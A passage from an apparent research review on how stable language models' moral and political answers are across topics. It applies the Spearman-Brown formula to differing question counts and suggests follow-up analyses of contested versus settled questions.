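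Nair and Wang interpret this as greater stability on everyday moral questions, but the everyday set is also about 22 times larger. Averages over fewer questions are noisier, and noise lowers correlations. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the effect of using only a fraction *n* of the questions:

new correlation = *n* · *r* / [1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*].

If two sets of long answers correlated at *r* = 0.90 over 1,360 dilemmas, using only 63 of them (*n* ≈ 0.046) would reduce the correlation to about 0.29 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The formula assumes that the dilemmas are interchangeable, which they aren't, so the real effect could be smaller. Repeating the analysis on random sets of 63 everyday dilemmas would show how much of the difference remains.

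### Why topics may differ

A real difference between topics is plausible. On settled matters, such as whether women should have equal rights, most of the training text may support the same side, and developers have little reason to teach a model to stay neutral. The same may be true of everyday dilemmas, because people broadly agree that honesty and respect matter even when they disagree about how to treat a particular friend. On contested issues, the training text contains strong arguments for both sides, and post-training often teaches the model to balance them or decline to answer. A small change in the prompt could then determine whether the model argues for a side, hedges or refuses.

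None of these studies tested that explanation. They measured stronger agreement on some subjects, more refusals on others and less stable long answers on a small set of contentious questions. Other results fit it only loosely. The models in Kennedy and colleagues' study all chose Democratic articles more often but split on economic ones, although economics is about as contested as party politics. In Nogueira and colleagues' conversations, the subjects on which Claude Opus 4.6 held positions depended on whether the user asked for its view.

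Vasilyev's results suggest that a broad label such as "contested" may be too crude. All 40 presidential actions were political, yet 95% of the scores had the same sign as the median score for that action. Scores varied more on some actions, including the expansion of parole and asylum admissions, which the chatbots scored as positive 54% of the time, negative 29% and zero 17%. A researcher could have people rate how divided the public is on each question, then check whether models' answers vary more on the divisive ones. Running the same questions on models before and after post-training would show whether the variation comes from the pretraining text or from post-training.
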